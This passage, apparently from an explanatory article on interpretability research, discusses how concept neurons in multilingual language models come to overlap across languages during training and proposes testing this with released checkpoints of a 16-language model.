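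Their second experiment suggests why such a dependence might grow in a multilingual model. For each of 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake", they scored how well every neuron detected sentences containing it, separately in each language. The high-scoring neurons differed between languages early in training but overlapped much more by the end. When they identified a concept's neurons using Spanish text and forced them on late in training, the model wrote about the concept in English.

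By then those neurons evidently carried the concept without its language. A network with separate neurons for "Haus" and "casa" could choose the right word from those neurons alone, but after they merge, it needs a language signal from elsewhere. The dependence would then increase because the representations had merged, whereas Quirke's team proposed interference as the cause in Pythia.

This is speculation, but it could be tested. Riemenschneider and Frank also trained their own model of about 257 million parameters on 16 languages and released checkpoints at powers of two and every 5,000 steps. Researchers could zero its language neurons at each checkpoint, as Tang's team did in finished models, to see whether the damage grows after the neurons have formed. To find a gate as well, they would have to repeat Quirke's patching at each checkpoint.
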